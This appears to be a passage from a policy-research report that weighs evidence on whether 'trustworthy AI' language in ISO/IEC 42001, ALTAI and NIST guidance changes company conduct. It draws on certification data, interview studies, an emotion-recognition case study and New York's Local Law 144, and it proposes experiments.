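| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors use the words | Audit reports, certificates, checklists | Plenty |
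| Companies do different things | Records of tests, staffing and releases from before and after, with similar companies for comparison | Interviews and companies' own statements |
| Systems behave differently | The same measurements on a system before and after | A few case studies, one of them detailed |

The certifier BSI (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as promoting "safe, responsible and trustworthy use of AI". KPMG (2025) announced its international entity's certificate as a sign of leadership in "responsible, ethical, and trustworthy AI". But the titles of the standard's controls don't use the word "trustworthy", so it serves more to describe the audit to customers than to define what auditors check.

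### The expert group's checklist in use

More than 350 people and organisations took part in the 2019 pilot of the EU expert group's assessment list. They answered an online survey, and the group also held in-depth interviews. The pilot was meant to improve the questions that became ALTAI. It did not compare AI systems before and after the list was used, so the number of participants is evidence of little more than interest.

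Later use is harder to count because an organisation can fill in ALTAI privately, but case studies give some idea of what happens when a team tries it. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Borg and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system still in development. They found most of the list applicable but thought the team could skip some questions on human agency and transparency. They also concluded that a supplier alone could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment. The study produced a plan for developing the system but did not measure any change in how it drove.

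In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) object that ALTAI's glossary leaves room for interpretation and that similar tools stay at a high level. They cite research on data protection law that found developers had trouble connecting legal requirements to technical choices, and they expect the same difficulty with the AI Act. Their prediction is reasonable, but they did not collect data on how developers use ALTAI.

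### Who holds a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is easier to trace, because companies often announce it. CEPA, a US policy institute, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Small firms have certificates too. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported on Dynascale, which supplies AI and workforce software to businesses including hotels, shops and shipping firms.

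The number of certified organisations is uncertain. BSI wrote in April 2026 that only a small number held a certificate. NovelVista, which sells training in the standard, cites unnamed "industry compilations" for an estimate of about 350 by the middle of the year. ISO's annual survey of certificates first included the standard in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), so official figures cannot yet show growth.

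If NovelVista's estimate of 350 certified organisations is roughly right, certification is still rare. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, or more than 270 for each of those organisations. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI standard is so new, and a few of the certified companies supply AI to a very large number of others.

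A certificate may also cover only part of a company. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later, auditors completed the first surveillance audit with no findings. Dynascale's auditors raised no nonconformities either.

Clean results like these are hard to interpret, because the companies may have prepared well or the auditors may have been easy to satisfy. The announcements are also a biased sample, since a company that fails an audit is unlikely to publicize it.

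Some of the companies promoting the standard have an interest in its success. KPMG (2026) said that the certification of its Canadian firm had given it experience to share with clients facing the same questions. KPMG's Swiss firm issues certificates, according to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025). The national firms are separate companies, so this does not necessarily break the rule that certifiers may not sell advice on management systems. But the network earns more if clients believe they need the certificate.

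Testing whether certification changes conduct would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones over several years. Nobody seems to have done this for ISO/IEC 42001, but it is feasible. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied almost 1,000 California companies, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard, with others that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that did grew faster. Their injury rates also fell slightly relative to the other group. But well-run companies may be more likely both to seek certification and to thrive, so even this design leaves some doubt about whether certification caused the differences.

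There is even less evidence for NIST's framework, because there are no certificates to count. Consultancies and professional associations sometimes survey companies on whether they use it. The answers have limited value because a bank that tests every model before release and a start-up that has only copied the framework's four functions onto a slide could both truthfully say yes. It would be more useful to ask companies, for example, when they last ran a test under Measure 2.11, which covers fairness, and what they did about the result.

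### What companies say they do

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations for *European AI Standards* about the standards being written for the AI Act. The organisations, which included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, had between five and 4,000 employees and worked in fields such as health care, finance, manufacturing and legal services.

The interviews contain some evidence that companies changed their conduct. Growth-stage start-ups in several high-risk industries had been aligning their work with the expected standards since mid-2023. Early-stage start-ups mostly had not, because they lacked staff and didn't know what the standards would require. Health care companies found the preparation easier, since they already had systems for complying with medical device law.

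Many interviewees did not know what evidence would count, especially for bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document its development process but was unsure how to validate its system's performance. A company can prepare for a process requirement such as "shall document" before the standard exists, but it cannot run a required test until a standard specifies the method.

| What interviewees estimated | Figure |
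|---|---|
| Staff dedicated to compliance, at a start-up with fewer than 20 employees | About €100,000 a year |
| Founders' or managers' time | 10% to 20% |
| Certification, at one medical technology company | More than €200,000 |
| Compliance, at legal technology companies | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |
| Time to implement a single standard | About 12 months |

These are mostly forecasts, and companies that oppose a rule have a reason to forecast high costs. Kilian and colleagues also had interests. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and also employs Ebel, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. A testing company gains from strict requirements, while members of a trade association usually gain from delay, so it is hard to tell which way these ties would bias the results. Kilian and colleagues recommended postponing the deadlines, which lawmakers did in 2026.

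In another interview study, *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) asked 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK directly about the expert group's seven requirements. They held one-hour structured interviews with people from their own professional networks who worked at companies that already used AI in their core business.

| Concern or observation | Interviewees who raised it, of 15 |
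|---|---|
| Explaining AI models is a key challenge | 13 |
| Companies rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| AI systems may contain embedded bias | 12 |
| Compliance relies too much on good faith | 11 |
| Companies lack systematic tests for bias | 6 |
| Companies have set up AI councils or steering committees | 3 |
| Auditors face financial pressure to approve | 2 |

Twelve people worried about bias, but the tests they described were usually informal and happened because one employee took an interest. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts presented senior managers with several versions of a model, and the managers chose mainly by expected profit. So people at these companies were aware of fairness concerns, but those concerns often had no budget and could not stop a release.

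Transparency was similarly limited at some of the companies. One interviewee described using SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output, to explain models to managers, which made the managers trust the models more. Another said their company had internal explanations but did not share them with the platform's users. A company can therefore adopt a well-known explanation method without telling the people affected anything new.

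McCormack and colleagues' sample was small and did not include machine learning engineers, who would know most about a company's tests. Companies may have run some bias tests that the interviewees did not know about. The interviews also cannot show a change over time, since nobody interviewed the same people before the guidelines came out.

When interviewees talked about auditors, they mostly meant those for older certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001. They described audits that checked whether documents existed more than whether they were any good. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and employees' bonuses could depend on getting the certificate. Only two interviewees raised financial pressure on auditors, but another field has much stronger evidence that such pressure matters.

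*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less. The limit and its wording were the same for both groups. Companies choose and pay the AI certifiers who audit them, as the Gujarat plants normally did with their auditors.

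### An emotion-recognition system before and after

The most detailed evidence of a change in a system comes from RIOT, an art installation. It shows visitors a film whose plot depends on the emotions that software reads from their faces. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the software and assessed it with a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered two of the questionnaire's six dimensions of trustworthiness, reliability and fairness.

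Their rebuilt version of the original model chose among anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Its average confidence was only 27%, close to the 25% that a random guess among four emotions would justify. Its training images had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could compare its accuracy between groups.

Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added a third set of images and used software to label each face by apparent sex, ethnicity and age. They also trained the model on images altered to imitate poor lighting, headscarves and hair across the face.

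| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Unknown | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between ethnic groups | Unknown | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Unknown | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.9% |

The improved model passed their assessment for both dimensions, which is evidence that a structured assessment can accompany a better product. The fairness questions led to work that the earlier developers had not done. Without the labels, nobody would have known how badly the software performed for older people.

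The audit's conclusion is less convincing than the improvements. Autischer and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 60%, but the model fell 14 points short for people over 70. They could not find more images of older people and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They listed the problem as a limitation, yet concluded that the gaps between groups were acceptable in every category they tested. They did not state the largest gap they would have accepted. The people who built the system decided what counted as a pass, like the hiring vendors who choose their own fairness measure.

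They also treated the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. The original model was right twice as often as its confidence implied, while the improved model's average confidence is about 10 points above its accuracy. The mismatch is smaller, but an operator who relied on the new model's confidence would now trust it too much.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the catalogue. The new model had more than 300,000 adjustable numbers, against about 1,700 in the old one, and more varied training images. These changes would probably have raised accuracy without any questionnaire. Autischer and colleagues found the low confidence by testing the model, whereas the catalogue relies mainly on documents. The labels on age, sex and ethnicity are easier to attribute to the catalogue, but a questionnaire on "product quality" with a question about accuracy by group would have led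 to the same labels.

### New York's single metric

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, takes a different approach to hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor calculate one metric, the *impact ratio*, within the year before use, rather than show that the tool is trustworthy. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use such a tool.

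The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the earlier hiring example with a single cut-off score, the software selected 38% of Group A and 24% of Group B:

24% ÷ 38% = 0.63

Any two auditors with the same data should get a ratio of 0.63. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer can publish the 0.63 and keep using the software, although the figure may help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

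Few employers visibly complied, even though the metric was precise. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. They found published audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may have been following the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

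In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

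Employers had little reason to publish under these conditions. Fines range up to $1,500 per violation, and a bad ratio on a public website could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit, so an employer that doubted it would be caught was safer not publishing.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors, and an exact formula is of little use without that data. People also disagreed about who qualified as an independent auditor.

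Local Law 144 shows that replacing a vague ideal with a precise metric is not enough to change what companies do, though it does not show that wording is unimportant. The law specified the calculation exactly but let employers judge whether they had to perform it. European drafters face the same problem, because a good test in prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, would not help job applicants if vendors could argue that their software was not high-risk.

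The comparison is also limited because New York's duty falls on employers, while most of the AI Act's technical duties fall on the companies that build the systems. No other city passed the same law without the metric, so nobody can say whether a vaguer law would have produced fewer than 18 reports.

### Experiments on words and labels

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) described automated decision systems under different names in studies with 397 and 622 participants. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and, in some cases, how much they trusted them.

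Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. People were more willing to trust and use an AI system that carried a certification label, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about whether the system worked well.

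The label's effect is useful to a company but risky for its customers, because people may respond to a label without knowing what the certifier examined. For example, a patient who saw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mentioned beside a triage result might well think the certifier had assessed that result.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about auditors, because the participants were members of the public who read short descriptions and gave an opinion. An auditor has a list of clauses and the company's records, and risks losing accreditation for careless work, which should reduce the influence of a word on the cover. Some influence may remain because auditors still have to judge whether a document is sufficient. McCormack and colleagues' interviewees thought this judgement made audits ambiguous. Langer and colleagues also compared names such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence",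 not "trustworthy" and "safe".

### Why the cause is hard to find

Between 2018 and 2021, European companies saw new data protection rules, the expert group's guidelines and the proposal for the AI Act. ChatGPT then brought AI into ordinary offices, and customers began asking their suppliers about it. A vendor that started testing for bias in 2023 could have been responding to any of these changes.

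Companies explaining their compliance work cite law and customers more than vocabulary. Some start-ups interviewed by Kilian and colleagues began preparing before any of the Act's standards existed because they expected a legal duty. KPMG's Canadian firm cited questions from business leaders, boards and regulators as the reason for its certificate. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy at a time when rigid laws could not keep up with the technology.

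A broader survey by IFAN, an international federation of standards users, fits this pattern. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports 861 responses, mostly from smaller companies and European organisations. Respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, and regulation and suppliers' requirements as their reasons for using them from day to day. However, the survey was not about AI, and people do not always know why their company does something. For example, a manager who says "our customers asked for it" may not know that the customers took their questions from a guideline on trustworthy AI.

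RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written after a workshop of researchers, officials and companies, warned that assessments could become "box-ticking". It described the use of existing toolkits as uneven, particularly among small and medium-sized companies. Six years after the expert group's guidelines, it called for research into which measures encourage the use of these toolkits.

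### A study that could settle it

The word "trustworthiness" could affect practice both when a committee decides what to require and when companies and auditors read the finished text. Testing these two effects requires separate experiments.

To test whether the word influenced the committee, researchers could imitate JTC 21's work on a small scale. They would recruit experienced drafters, divide them at random into panels and give every panel the same legal article and background papers. Half the panels would write a standard for "trustworthy AI" and half a standard for "safe AI". Reviewers who did not know which term each panel had been given would count the subjects covered, the test methods and the thresholds in each standard. If the "trustworthy" panels wrote more clauses on fairness or redress, the word would have shaped the requirements.

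For companies, the researchers would need to separate the word from the content. They could give volunteers one of four versions of a guide to human oversight, again at random:

| | "Trustworthy AI" on the cover and throughout | "Safe AI" on the cover and throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Company shall document its oversight measures | Version A | Version B |
| Company shall also plant errors and report how many users catch | Version C | Version D |

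A year later, an outside laboratory would plant errors in each company's system and measure how many its users caught. A difference between A and B, or between C and D, would come from the word, while a difference between A and C would come from the required test. The companies should neither choose nor pay the laboratory, to avoid the problem in Gujarat.

An experiment with auditors would be cheaper. Each auditor would receive the same company file under one of the two names, with ten hidden faults, such as a missing test record. Suppose auditors normally find 60% of the faults. To have an 80% probability of detecting a change to 70%, the researchers would need about 350 chances to find a fault under each name, or about 35 auditors per group. The actual number would be closer to 70 per group, because careful auditors tend to find most of the faults and careless ones tend to miss most of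 them, so ten results from one auditor provide less information than ten results from ten auditors.

Volunteers may behave differently from companies under a legal duty, so researchers should also study the AI Act itself. The duties for recruitment software start in December 2027, eight months before those for AI in regulated products. The Act uses the word "trustworthy" for both. If recruitment software improves faster than AI in regulated products when its duties begin, the law explains the improvement better than the vocabulary does.

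Suppose the error rate on a fixed set of difficult cases falls from 20% to 14% for recruitment software over this period, and from 18% to 16% for AI in regulated products. The second group shows how much systems were improving anyway, so the estimated effect of the duties is 6 minus 2, or 4 points. That estimate would be too low if makers of regulated products prepared early, and it could be too high or too low if the two kinds of product were improving at different speeds for other reasons. Researchers could check for different speeds by measuring both groups several times before the duties start, but they would need to begin in the first half of 2027.
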